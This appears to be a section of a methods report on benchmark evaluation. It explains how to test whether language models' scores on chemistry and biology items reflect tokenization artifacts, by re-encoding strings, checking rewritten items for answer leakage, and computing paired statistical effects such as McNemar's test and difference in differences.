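Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested this with invented drugs such as *dimicillin*, which combines a made-up beginning with a real ending. They gave ten models four options: the definition that fits the ending, two unrelated definitions, and a statement that the drug does not exist. The models chose the fitting definition more often for these names than for names with made-up endings. In a further test, models tended to accept even *tablecillin* as a real medicine. The effect varied by drug class. When the researchers combined each ending with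 ten different beginnings, few endings had a consistent effect on the two 7-billion-parameter models they examined.

To find out how much models depend on name endings for real drugs, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name. The table illustrates the method for ampicillin, using invented probabilities that a model chooses the correct definition.

| Name | Beginning | Ending | Probability of the correct definition |
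|---|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | Real | Real | 0.9 |
| dimicillin | Made up | Real | 0.7 |
| ampiglimto | Real | Made up | 0.3 |
| dimiglimto | Made up | Made up | 0.2 |

The real name adds 0.7 to the probability compared with the fully made-up one (0.9 − 0.2). The ending alone adds 0.5, or 71 percent of that increase, and the beginning alone adds 0.1, or 14 percent. The remaining 14 percent appears only when the two parts occur together, which indicates knowledge of the specific drug. If one share exceeds the others by at least 10 percentage points, the drug goes into that category, so this model would depend mainly on the ending for ampicillin.

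Qwen 2.5 7B relied mainly on the name's ending for 206 of 653 real drugs and on the whole name for 157. For another 250, it did not reliably distinguish the real name from a made-up one. It picked the correct definition about 80 percent of the time in the first group and 79 percent in the second, so accuracy alone would not have shown for which drugs it relied on the whole name.

If the evaluator replaces such a name in a benchmark item with SMILES, accuracy may drop because the hint is gone, in which case the original score overstated what the model knew. Replacing SMILES with a name can add a hint, and the resulting gain can make it look as if the model had only struggled to read the notation. The evaluator should check whether any part of the new name points to one of the answer options. If it does, a common name without a telling ending may be a better choice.

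Names can also mislead models. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. The models often took the names literally, which can lead to errors because New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. For *Compound Danshen Tablets*, the models typically found the herb in the name, but most also added other common herbs that did not belong. Li, Cai and colleagues also report that Gallifant and colleagues found that brand names can confuse models because medical texts mostly use the standard name of a drug or its active ingredient. Replacing a brand name with a standard one may therefore raise accuracy because the standard name is more familiar, even if both names have equally awkward tokens.

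### Biological notations

No study seems to compare biological notations as systematically as MolRepBench compares chemical ones, so the following swaps are based on reasoning alone.

Writing DNA as RNA replaces every T with a U. The sequence ATGGCCAAATAA becomes AUGGCCAAAUAA, which has the same length and carries the same information. The tokens will probably differ, because UAA and TAA occur in different contexts in ordinary text. The swap is easy to reverse, but it suits only questions whose answers don't depend on the distinction between DNA and RNA.

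Proteins can be written in one-letter code, where methionine-alanine-lysine is MAK, or in three-letter code, where it is Met-Ala-Lys. The three-letter code separates neighbouring amino acids, but it also means the model does not need to know that K stands for lysine, so a higher score could come from that instead of the change in tokenization. The strongest models in SubTokenTest handled such codes almost perfectly, so the swap probably matters mainly for weaker models or for answers without reasoning.

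Translating DNA into protein changes too much for this purpose. It partly answers any question about what the sequence encodes, and translating the protein back into DNA has no unique result, since both GCC and GCT encode alanine. Gene names carry the same risk as drug names. Replacing the symbol *lacZ* with the name of the gene's product, beta-galactosidase, reveals that the product is an enzyme that acts on a type of sugar bond, which the symbol does not indicate.

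### Choosing a swap

A swap is a reasonable test of segmentation only if it leaves the notation and its information almost unchanged. Other swaps mainly test whether the model can read a notation, or whether it knows a fact once it has identified the molecule.

| Swap | What it changes besides the tokens | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES with explicit bonds | A somewhat unusual appearance | Segmentation |
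| DNA to RNA | The type of molecule | Segmentation, if the type is irrelevant |
| SMILES with renumbered rings | A convention, with most cuts left in place | Reliance on familiar strings |
| Canonical to randomized or Kekulized SMILES | Atom order or ring bonds, and possible shortcuts | Notation reading |
| SMILES to SELFIES, InChI, CML or MolJSON | Familiarity and the information on display | Notation reading |
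| SMILES to a name | Recall and possible hints | Knowledge about an identified molecule |
| Brand name to standard name | Familiarity and possible hints | Knowledge of names |

Control items in ordinary prose have no molecule to convert. The nearest equivalent is to replace a term the model needs to understand with an exact synonym, such as *heart attack* with *myocardial infarction*, but this only measures how less familiar wording affects accuracy. For molecules with rings, the renumbered form is a closer comparison. The evaluator can run each item three times, in canonical SMILES, with explicit bonds, and with renumbered rings. If explicit bonds raise accuracy and renumbering does not, the new token boundaries are the most likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because explicit bonds also lengthen the string and state each bond's type, so the evaluator should leave out questions about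 bond types.

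## Rewording the question or describing the string in plain language

The word "paraphrase" can refer to two changes to an item. An evaluator can reword the question and leave the technical string alone, which measures how sensitive the model is to ordinary wording. Or the evaluator can keep the question and describe the string in plain language, so that the model no longer has to read the string. For example, an item might ask, "How many hydrogen atoms does Cc1ccccc1 have?" A rewording would be "What is the number of hydrogen atoms in Cc1ccccc1?" A description would be "How many hydrogen atoms does a benzene ring with one methyl group attached have?"

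Only describing the string in plain language can reveal a problem with the string. Rewording the question leaves the string unchanged, so the resulting change in accuracy serves as a baseline.

### How much wording alone changes a score

The shifts can be large. In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-weight models on 16,637 multiple-choice questions about general facts from Wikidata, a public database. They put each question into seven neutral instruction frames, including basic, concise, conversational and official ones, without changing the question, the options or the correct answer.

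Switching from the basic frame to the concise one lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 14B by 26.53 points and raised that of Granite 3.3 8B by 14.77 points. Qwen led by 14 points with the basic frame and trailed by 27 with the concise one, although both models answered the same questions.

These are the two most extreme results among 18 models and six alternative frames, and Chetvergov and colleagues did not test them individually for significance. Some features of the test may also have enlarged them. Every question had an "I don't know" option, so a new instruction could change how often a model declined to answer. Qwen 2.5 7B chose this option for most questions and scored below chance. WMDP's four-option questions have no standard "I don't know" option. Most of the models also had to answer with a single token, which left no room for reasoning. Still, the overall differences between frames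 were significant for all 18 models.

Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the questions in *BioPulse-QA*, their benchmark on recent drug labels, clinical trials and medical guidelines. Each prompt includes the source text. They scored four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, from 0 to 1 by how much each answer overlapped with the reference answer. Across the 12 combinations of model and document type, paraphrasing changed the score by between −0.085 and +0.15. Seven scores rose, four fell and one stayed the same. The average change was +0.006, but the average size of a change, ignoring direction, was 0.048.

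Typing errors mattered less. They left eight of the 12 scores unchanged, and the other changes ranged from −0.06 to +0.01. A misspelled word usually has different tokens from the correct one, so this result fits the earlier finding that models handle unusual segmentations of prose fairly well. It is weak evidence about technical strings, however, because the correct spelling was often in the source text and the test measured reading more than recall.

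### What a segmentation effect has to exceed

Suppose an evaluator rewrites a set of DNA items with spaced sequences and new wording, and accuracy rises by 5 points. If new wording alone can move that model's accuracy by 6 points, the gain is no evidence of a segmentation artifact. In the opening section's example, a mild artifact lowered the total chemistry score by only 4.4 points, so even a modest wording effect could hide it or be mistaken for it.

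The simplest remedy is to keep the wording identical in both forms, so that any effect it has mostly cancels out. Some re-encodings need extra words, though, such as a sentence that explains the separators. For these, the evaluator can write three or four neutral rewordings that keep the original string and measure accuracy on each. In an invented example, a model scores 52 percent on the original items and 49, 51 and 55 percent on three rewordings. A re-encoded score of 56 percent would be barely outside this range, but 68 percent would be hard to attribute to wording.

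The range has to come from the model under test. The 26.53 points in PROOF describe one model's response to one instruction, so they are not a general threshold. The main comparison is also worth repeating with a second instruction frame, because a request for a concise answer may stop a model from reasoning, which can hide the benefit of separators. The settings that control how each token is chosen should stay fixed too, since changing them in PROOF moved accuracy by up to 15.7 points.

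### Descriptions that supply the answer

A description can produce a much larger gain than any rewording. *Lost in Tokenization* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions about proteins' function, metabolic pathway or location in the cell. The models received the protein's sequence, a description of the protein, or both. DeepSeek-V3 graded each answer from 0 to 100 against a database entry. The first three models in the table specialize in science, and the others are general-purpose.

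| Model | Sequence only | Description only | Both | Change from adding the sequence to the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | 43.33 | 86.15 | 84.03 | −2.12 |
| Evolla | 59.93 | 74.02 | 70.53 | −3.49 |
| NatureLM | 6.82 | 39.50 | 38.86 | −0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.77 | 84.99 | 86.03 | +1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.25 | 87.19 | 86.98 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5 | 39.83 | 75.76 | 76.45 | +0.69 |

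Zhuang and colleagues conclude that current ways of feeding sequences to language models are a fundamental obstacle, and that the raw sequence acts as noise. The descriptions improved results by 14 to 46 points, but they did much more than make the sequence readable.

To write the descriptions, the researchers ran software that recognizes known protein parts and searches a database for similar proteins. They then copied the similar proteins' Gene Ontology terms, which are standardized statements about what a protein does and where it is found. They never used the tested protein's own database record, and they regard this as protection against leaking the answer. But a close relative often has the same function, so its terms can still contain the answer. One of their harmless examples is a question about a protein's pathway. The correct answer is the production of UMP, a building block of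 RNA, and the description includes a term for the pathways that form UMP. With Gene Ontology terms alone, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.02, almost as high as with the full description.

In effect, the software had already done the biological analysis, and the model only had to summarize the result. A model that lacked the relevant knowledge could show the same gain. In a separate experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models on text from which they had removed material on dual-use biology. These models did poorly on questions about the subject, but they did well on a set of 1,000 such questions when the prompt included a research abstract with the answer.

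The evidence that the sequence acts as noise is also mixed. Zhuang and colleagues repeat that adding it "consistently degrades performance" in the abstract of the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In the 2025 scores above, however, it slightly helped DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5. A smaller DNA experiment with GPT-4o and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 supports their claim better, since both models did best with the description alone. But adding readable text can also lower scores. When the researchers added a description from another program to the Gene Ontology terms, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 84.02 to 77.78, a larger drop than the sequence caused in any of the six models. Any less useful addition to the prompt may therefore lower the score, regardless of how it is tokenized.

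Comparing the models also does not show whether tokenization caused the low scores. Intern-S1 has a specialized tokenizer for sequences, yet it scored only 2 to 4 points higher than the general-purpose models when given the sequence alone. Evolla, which processes proteins through a separate component, did better, but its developers had also trained it on protein data. Predicting a protein's function from its letters is difficult, and experts normally leave it to software, so many of the low scores probably reflect a missing skill.

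A description can also lose information. Zhuang and colleagues' software produced the same description for a protein and a mutant that differs from it in two amino acids, so no model could use that description to answer a question about the mutation. A fair description should state only what a competent reader could see in the string, and it should include enough to reconstruct the string. This is feasible for small molecules and short sequences, but for a protein of several hundred amino acids, any description short enough to be useful will leave something out.

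### What the answer options give away

In a multiple-choice test, a model can sometimes find the correct answer without reading the question. O'Brien and colleagues gave three open-weight models only the answer options from the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. The models chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time, about twice the rate of blind guessing. Always picking the longest option gave the correct answer 46 percent of the time. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly, leaving 868.

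They also created a fill-in form, in which the model never sees the options together. The evaluation software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusts for the answer's length, and selects the most probable one. This doesn't work for questions that require comparing the options, such as those with "all of the above", so they removed those questions, which left 1,076.

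The table shows the accuracy of two of their models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text and the other on text from which they had removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. Guessing yields about 25 percent in every row.

| Questions | Number | Unfiltered model (%) | Filtered model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.79 | 39.91 |
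| Answerable from the options alone | 405 | 73.33 | 49.14 |
| Remaining after their removal | 868 | 43.20 | 34.68 |
| Fill-in form | 1,076 | 36.34 | 24.44 |

The filtered model scored at chance in the fill-in form, but almost 10 points above chance on the 868 remaining questions. Those questions may therefore still contain some clues, or the filtered model may have kept some knowledge that only the options bring out. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the fill-in set still includes many of the 405 questions that the 868-question subset leaves out. The 405 questions may also be easier for legitimate reasons, since a model that knows the subject can sometimes infer the question from the options and then answer it.

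Clues in the answer options can hide a segmentation artifact. A model that can answer an item from its options will be right in both surface forms, whether or not it can read the string. Suppose this is true of 32 percent of the at-risk items, the same share as in the full biology set, and an artifact lowers accuracy on the rest by 20 points. The evaluator would then measure an effect of only about 14 points (0.68 × 20).

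Rewording can also create a false effect by adding clues to the answer. If only the correct option contains a string, replacing it with a description may make that option the longest. The new wording may also share a word with the correct option or resemble it. For instance, the control question "Which enzyme breaks down the sugar in milk?" becomes much easier if "lactose" replaces "the sugar in milk", because the answer is lactase. Before comparing surface forms, the evaluator should therefore remove items that models other than the one under test can answer from the options alone.

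The fill-in form avoids comparisons between options, but if the answers are molecules or sequences, their probabilities depend on how the tokenizer splits them. Re-encoding the answers therefore changes those probabilities even if the model's knowledge is the same. The form is safest when the string appears only in the question and the answers are ordinary words. The form also requires access to token probabilities.

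### Formats that add work

Some changes lower accuracy even though they keep every word of the original question. Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, presented WMDP biology questions in pairs and required the model to answer both together. Accuracy fell sharply, especially for smaller models. They then tried a layout with 16 options, each combining an answer to the first question with an answer to the second, and accuracy per question again dropped considerably.

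Unfamiliarity with the format explains only part of this. Fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on paired chemistry questions improved their scores on paired questions, but the models still did clearly worse on pairs than on single questions. Showing them four solved pairs first made no significant difference.

The paired questions contained the same strings as the single questions, so the drop in scores can't show that segmentation made the strings hard to read. It also can't show that the models lacked the knowledge, since they had answered many of the same questions correctly when asked them singly. Pairing adds work to the last step because the model has to keep two problems apart and combine the results. A model that scores well on single questions but poorly on pairs may be less useful in practice.

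Irrelevant text can have a similar effect. Ivanov and Volkov also added city names as wrong options to the biology questions. Accuracy fell by 9 to 13 percent of its original value with ten options instead of four, and by 11 to 17 percent with 26. For a model that normally scores 85 percent, the drop with ten options is about 8 to 11 percentage points.

Descriptions are often much longer than the strings they replace, so the control items should get longer in a similar way. In "Which organ produces insulin?", for example, the evaluator could replace "insulin" with "the hormone that lowers blood sugar". The match is imperfect because the definition may change what the model has to recall, but it gives some idea of how much a longer, less direct question lowers accuracy.

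### Writing and checking equivalent versions

An evaluator needs evidence that a rewritten item still asks the same thing. BioPulse-QA's review process is a partial model. GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers, and two experts with clinical training independently reviewed those that required clinical judgement, checking whether the questions were clear and the answers and reasoning correct. For re-encoding, the experts should also answer the rewritten item themselves, because a reviewer who already knows the intended answer can easily overlook an ambiguity.

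The following procedure applies this idea to descriptions:

1. A writer who sees the question and the string, but not the options or the correct answer, describes what the string contains. The writer leaves out names, uses and effects.
2. A second person reconstructs the string from the description. For molecules, software can compare the InChIKeys of the two structures.
3. Two experts independently answer the new version without seeing the original or the correct answer, and give a one-sentence reason.
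4. The experts then compare both versions and note any fact that appears in only one of them.
5. Three readers who lack the knowledge that the item tests try to answer the original and then the new version. They state which options they ruled out and why.

The reasons in the third step matter because two experts who guessed would both be right about 6 percent of the time (0.25²). The last step is the leakage check. For biology items, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released could supplement the human readers, since these models can use information in a prompt but have learned little about the subject. But they are small, so their failure to find a clue doesn't prove there is none.

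The evaluator should reject a version if the reconstruction differs from the original, if either expert answers wrongly, or if the experts find an added or missing fact that bears on the question. The evaluator should also reject it if the readers can rule out an option for a reason the original did not provide. The writer may then try again. If no version passes, the evaluator removes both forms of the item from the comparison, so the two sets still contain the same items. A rewording that keeps the string does not need the reconstruction, but the other checks still apply.

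These decisions should be final before anyone sees the tested model's answers, and the evaluator should report how many items failed. Long or complicated strings will probably fail more often, so the remaining items may understate the problem. It is also best not to let the tested model or a closely related model write or screen the new versions. Chetvergov and colleagues used a Qwen model to screen 20,266 candidate questions and rejected 1,780 on that basis, and they acknowledge that this could have favoured the style of the Qwen models they tested. Descriptions take experts' time, so it makes sense to start with the items where the string matters most.

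### One item in five drafts

Ethyl butanoate is a harmless, fruity-smelling flavouring. It is an ester, a compound that water can split into an acid and an alcohol. The original item reads, "Which two products form when water splits the ester CCCC(=O)OCC?" The options are acetic acid and butanol, butanoic acid and ethanol, pentanoic acid and methanol, and propanoic acid and propanol. The second is correct. Neither length nor carbon count gives it away, because it isn't the longest option and all four options contain six carbon atoms in total.

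A rewording for the baseline could be "Water breaks down the ester CCCC(=O)OCC. What are the two products?" The table instead shows five attempts to replace the string. Its results are invented but plausible.

| Replacement for the string | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Ethyl butanoate | Rejected, because the readers match the two parts of the name to ethanol and butanoic acid |
| A fruity-smelling flavouring | Rejected, because many esters fit and nobody can reconstruct the molecule |
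| A straight chain of four carbon atoms and one of two, joined by an oxygen atom, with another oxygen double-bonded to a carbon next to the first | Rejected, because one expert answers butanoic acid and ethanol, and the other acetic acid and butanol |
| An ester with a straight four-carbon acid part and a two-carbon alcohol part | Rejected, because readers who know chemical names but not how esters react can pick the answer |
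| A straight chain of four carbon atoms, whose last carbon has a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another, with a two-carbon chain attached to the single-bonded oxygen | Accepted |

The third draft fails because it doesn't specify which of the two chains carries the double-bonded oxygen, so both experts reason correctly but about different molecules. The fourth draft identifies the right molecule, but it also includes some of what the item tests, namely which part becomes the acid and which the alcohol.

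The accepted version states the chain lengths, which the model would otherwise have to count in the string. This is acceptable here because counting the atoms is part of the reading step. The same description would give away the answer to an item that asked for the number of carbon atoms.

If a model does better with such descriptions across many items, and the controls do not improve, it probably has the chemistry knowledge but has trouble with the strings. The trouble may come from the tokenizer or from having learned too little about SMILES, and the description cannot show which because it removes both difficulties. Running the same items with explicit bonds, as in C-C-C-C(=O)-O-C-C, can help separate them.

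## Running the comparison and calculating the effect

The evaluator needs the model's answers to the same items in every form to average out lucky guesses and to use the control items to subtract the drop in performance that re-encoding causes.

### Setting up the runs

Everything except the surface form stays fixed: the model version, the instructions, the reasoning setting, the limit on answer length and the scoring rules. The provider should also stay the same. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Mixing the forms in random order within one run also helps, because any change on the provider's side then affects all forms alike.

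Each item needs several runs per form. According to NAAIMES, answers vary even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable token. A stable total can hide this variation. In a retest reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems of one type in the first run and 8 in the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18 without any re-encoding. An evaluator should therefore run the original form at least twice to estimate how many changes to expect from chance.

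Before the first run, the evaluator should finalize the item lists and write down the forms and the main comparison. *Calculation and rejection diverge* did this for its planned comparisons and labeled the others exploratory. NAAIMES recommends tuning prompts on separate items, and suggests as a starting point using 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test. On a benchmark with 60 at-risk items, that would leave only 12 to 18 for the comparison. Tuning on made-up strings, as with the choice of separator, avoids this loss.

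Finally, the evaluator should record whether each answer was right, wrong, a refusal or unreadable. *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, which proposes a statistical framework for evaluations, uses similar categories instead of a simple right or wrong. The evaluator can then calculate the effect twice, once counting refusals as incorrect and once using only the items that the model answered in both forms. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) similarly compares questionnaire scores in Chinese and English only where a model gave a valid answer in both. It tests separately whether the language changed the number of non-answers.

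### The form effect

With one run per form, every item falls into one of four groups. The table shows an invented result for 200 at-risk items, where *b* is the number of items the model got right only when re-encoded and *c* is the number it got right only in the original form.

| | Right in the original | Wrong in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Right when re-encoded | 88 | 30 (*b*) |
| Wrong when re-encoded | 12 (*c*) | 70 |

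The form effect is the accuracy in the re-encoded form minus the accuracy in the original form. The 88 items answered correctly in both forms cancel out, which leaves (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of items. Here the effect is (30 − 12)/200, or +9 percentage points, as accuracy rises from 50 to 59 percent.

To calculate the standard error, we can score each item +1 if it counts toward *b*, −1 if it counts toward *c* and 0 otherwise. The form effect is the average of these scores, and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. In the example this is √(42 − 1.62)/200, or 3.2 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the effect, from 2.8 to 15.2 points.

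If an evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the two forms as tests with different questions, the standard error would be 5.0 points and the interval would run from −0.7 to 18.7, which includes zero. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that, across 40 comparisons between models from a public leaderboard, the paired test typically needed less than half the number of items given by a common unpaired formula (median ratio 2.15).

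McNemar's test checks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance. If the form made no difference, an item that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. The test excludes items with the same outcome in both forms because they contain no information about this. Its usual statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), which is 17²/42 = 6.9 in the example and gives a p-value of about 0.009. This statistic is an approximation for larger samples, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact version when *b* + *c* is below 25. The exact version treats the changed items as coin flips and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

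With several runs per form, the evaluator calculates each item's share of correct answers in each form and takes the difference. The form effect is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*n*. Here *n* is the number of items, which is still 200 after five runs of each. Counting the runs as 1,000 separate items would make the confidence interval much too narrow.

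Related items cause a similar problem. If ten questions concern the same molecule, a model that misreads the molecule's notation may get all ten wrong, so they provide less evidence than ten questions about different molecules. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found the benchmark too small to separate four of the pairs reliably. When he accounted for the relatedness of questions in the same subject, that rose to six pairs. For at-risk items, the evaluator should group the questions that share a string and calculate the standard error from the groups.

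These intervals treat the items as a sample from a larger set of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on that larger set "generalized accuracy" and performance on the fixed list of questions "benchmark accuracy". An evaluator who only wants to know whether segmentation lowered a published score needs benchmark accuracy, which has a narrower interval but requires repeated runs to estimate.

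### Subtracting the cost of re-encoding

Suppose that the same model also answers 200 control items, and that *b* is 8 and *c* is 14.

| Items | Original (%) | Re-encoded (%) | Form effect (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk | 50 | 59 | +9 | 3.2 |
| Control | 57 | 54 | −3 | 2.3 |

The difference in differences is 9 − (−3) = 12 points. Its standard error is √(3.2² + 2.3²) = 3.9 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 20 points.

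The control effect alone is not statistically significant (p = 0.29, using the exact McNemar's test, since only 22 control items changed). But the data are compatible with a loss of more than 7 points as well as with a small gain, so it would be wrong to treat the loss as zero and report the uncorrected 9 points. The wider interval for the difference in differences reflects this uncertainty.

The calculation assumes that, apart from any segmentation artifact, re-encoding affects both sets of items equally. If it doesn't, the result is off by the difference. For example, if the added spaces themselves lower accuracy by 3 points on the controls but only 1 point on the at-risk items, the artifact accounts for 10 points, not 12. If there were no artifact at all, the re-encoding would have to raise accuracy on the at-risk items by 9 points in some other way, perhaps by supplying a hint. The statistical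 interval doesn't cover this kind of error, so the checks on the re-encoded items matter as much as the arithmetic.

### Floors, ceilings and the logistic alternative

A re-encoding is unlikely to lower accuracy by the same number of percentage points on both sets if they differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose it halves the odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) on every item. At-risk items that start at 50 percent fall to 33.3 percent, but controls that start at 95 percent fall only to 90.5 percent because they are near the ceiling. The difference in differences is then about −12 points, even though the re-encoding had the same effect on the odds in both sets. This would completely hide an artifact as large as the one in the example.

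The choice of scale can also change which model appears to gain more. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* found that switching from SMILES to CML raised accuracy at counting hydrogen-bond donors from 30 to 79 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 81 to 98 percent for GPT-5.4-Mini. Qwen gained more in percentage points (49 against 17), but GPT's odds of a correct answer rose by a larger factor (about 11 against about 9).

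A logistic model measures all effects as changes in the odds:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *u* + *β*₁*F* + *β*₂*FR*

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer and *u* is the item's easiness. *F* is 1 for the re-encoded form and 0 for the original, and *R* is 1 for at-risk items and 0 for controls. *β*₁ is the effect of re-encoding, and *β*₂ is the extra effect on at-risk items, which corresponds to the difference in differences.

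With one run per form, the evaluator can estimate both by hand from the ratio of *b* to *c*. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses such ratios to compare 27 versions of a prompt on the same 164 programming problems. In the worked example, the ratio is 30/12 = 2.5 for the at-risk items and 8/14 = 0.57 for the controls. The first is 4.4 times the second, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.5 to 13. Because each item has its own *u*, this result doesn't depend on whether the two sets are equally difficult. In the ceiling example, both ratios would be 0.5, so the model would correctly show no artifact.

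If the evaluator has repeated runs or results from several language models, software can fit the statistical model as a mixed model, which treats the items' easiness as random variation around an average. NIST recommends considering mixed models. When it tried them on the results of 22 language models, they often measured uncertainty more precisely than simple averages did. But they need more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

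The ordinary logistic model allows accuracy on four-option items to fall to zero, but guessing keeps it at about 25 percent. Accuracy of 30 percent can therefore fall by only about 5 points, however disruptive the re-encoding is. The evaluator can account for guessing by replacing the predicted probability *p* with 0.25 + 0.75*p*, but this helps little if accuracy on most items is already at about 25 percent. It seems best to report the result in both points and odds. If the two show effects in opposite directions, the conclusion depends on the choice of scale, and better-matched controls are the only real remedy.

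### How many items the comparison needs

Before running the test, the evaluator should calculate the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Kotawala gives the standard formula for paired tests, 2.80*σ*/√*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the item differences. The factor 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With one run per form, *σ*² is the share of items whose outcome changes, minus the square of the effect.

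The table assumes that 20 percent of items change outcome. The last column also assumes that there are as many controls as items and that the average effect on the controls is zero.

| At-risk items | Comparable to | Form effect alone (points) | Difference in differences (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | The opening section's example of at-risk chemistry items | 15 | 22 |
| 101 | The text-only part of VCT | 12 | 17 |
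| 200 | The worked example | 9 | 12 |
| 408 | All WMDP chemistry questions | 6 | 9 |
| 1,273 | All WMDP biology questions | 3.5 | 5 |

The larger numbers are optimistic because only some of a benchmark's items are at risk. Adding controls helps a little. Using four controls for each of 60 at-risk items lowers the detectable difference from 22 to 17 points, but adding more controls could never bring it below 15.

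The limits are less serious for the total score. If the 60 at-risk items are part of a 408-question test, an artifact of 22 points on those items lowers the total score by only 3.2 points. The comparison would therefore probably detect any artifact that changes the total by more than that.

Repeated runs reduce random variation. Suppose 20 percent of items change outcome between forms, but 10 percent change when the model answers the original form twice. About half of the variance is then random. Five runs per form would cut the random part to a fifth, and the smallest detectable form effect for 408 items would fall from about 6 to just under 5 points. More runs would hardly help, because the remaining variation comes from real differences between items.

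The exact test can't reach significance with very few changes. Five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.063, and six give 0.031. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of methods for making AI agents more reliable, had 60 tasks per benchmark, so even if no task got worse, an improvement had to reach 10 points to be significant. A method that truly improved 5 percent of tasks would have reached significance only 7.9 percent of the time, and detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks. A nonsignificant result should therefore always come with its interval, which shows how large an artifact the test could have missed.

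Power calculators can lead an evaluator to plan too small a test. Kotawala compared five tools and formulas for a paired test of 65 against 60 percent accuracy. The test needed 1,028 items, but three of the five led to 515, about half as many, when he applied the usual correction for pairing to their output.

### Why the best form for each item misleads

Counting an item as correct if the model gets it right in any of five surface forms rewards repeated guessing, even if the aim is to find the form that best reveals what the model knows. The same problem arises with random segmentations. With four answer options, independent guessing on each of the five forms would alone raise the score from 25 to 76 percent (1 − 0.75⁵).

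The inflation depends on how often the model guesses, so applying the same rule to the controls doesn't solve the problem. If the model guesses on 60 percent of the at-risk items and 40 percent of the controls, the rule adds about 31 points to the at-risk score and 21 to the control score. The evaluator would then report an artifact of about 10 points when there is none.

A determined user who tried several forms wouldn't know which of the conflicting answers was correct. A majority vote over the five forms represents this situation better, since a guessing model would still be right only about 25 percent of the time.

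Choosing the form with the highest average over all items is a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose five re-encodings of 200 items have no real effect, and each changes the outcome of 20 percent of the items at random. The best of the five will still show a gain of 2 to 3 points on average. The chance of at least one falsely significant result also rises to 23 percent if the five tests are independent.

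The simplest solution is to name one main form in advance. If several forms matter equally, the evaluator can use Holm's correction, as *Calculation and rejection diverge* does for its 40 tests. The evaluator sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant. The 12-point difference in the worked example has a p-value of about 0.002. After correction for five forms, it would be about 0.012, which is still significant.

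### Comparing models from different developers

A score can rank developers fairly only if the test works the same way for all their models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, call this property measurement invariance: models of equal ability have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when a single item violates measurement invariance. A badly tokenized string could cause DIF, but so could a topic that is rare in one developer's training text.

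Re-encoding helps distinguish these causes. In the invented results below, model A is from the worked example and model B is from another developer. Both score 57 percent on the controls in their original form, so they appear to be about equally capable.

| Model | At-risk, original (%) | At-risk, re-encoded (%) | Controls, original (%) | Controls, re-encoded (%) | Difference in differences (points) |
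|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 59 | 57 | 54 | 12 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 57 | 55 | 2 |

Model A trails by 10 points on the at-risk items as originally written but by only 1 point after re-encoding. The form-by-family interaction is the difference between the two models' results in the last column, which is also 10 points here. It measures how much more re-encoding helped one developer's model than the other's. In a logistic model, it is a further term that depends on the form, the type of item and the developer.

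If model B's result has the same standard error as model A's and their chance errors are independent, the 95 percent interval for this interaction runs from about −1 to 21 points. The evidence that the models differ is therefore inconclusive, even though the effect is significant for A and not for B. With 200 items of each type, the test could reliably detect only interactions of about 16 points or more.

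An interaction doesn't prove that the tokenizer is responsible. ChemDFM-R and the Qwen model it was built from responded very differently to a change of notation, even though they presumably share a tokenizer. Two models also can't represent two whole families, so an evaluator with only one or two models per developer should report a difference between those particular models, not between the families.

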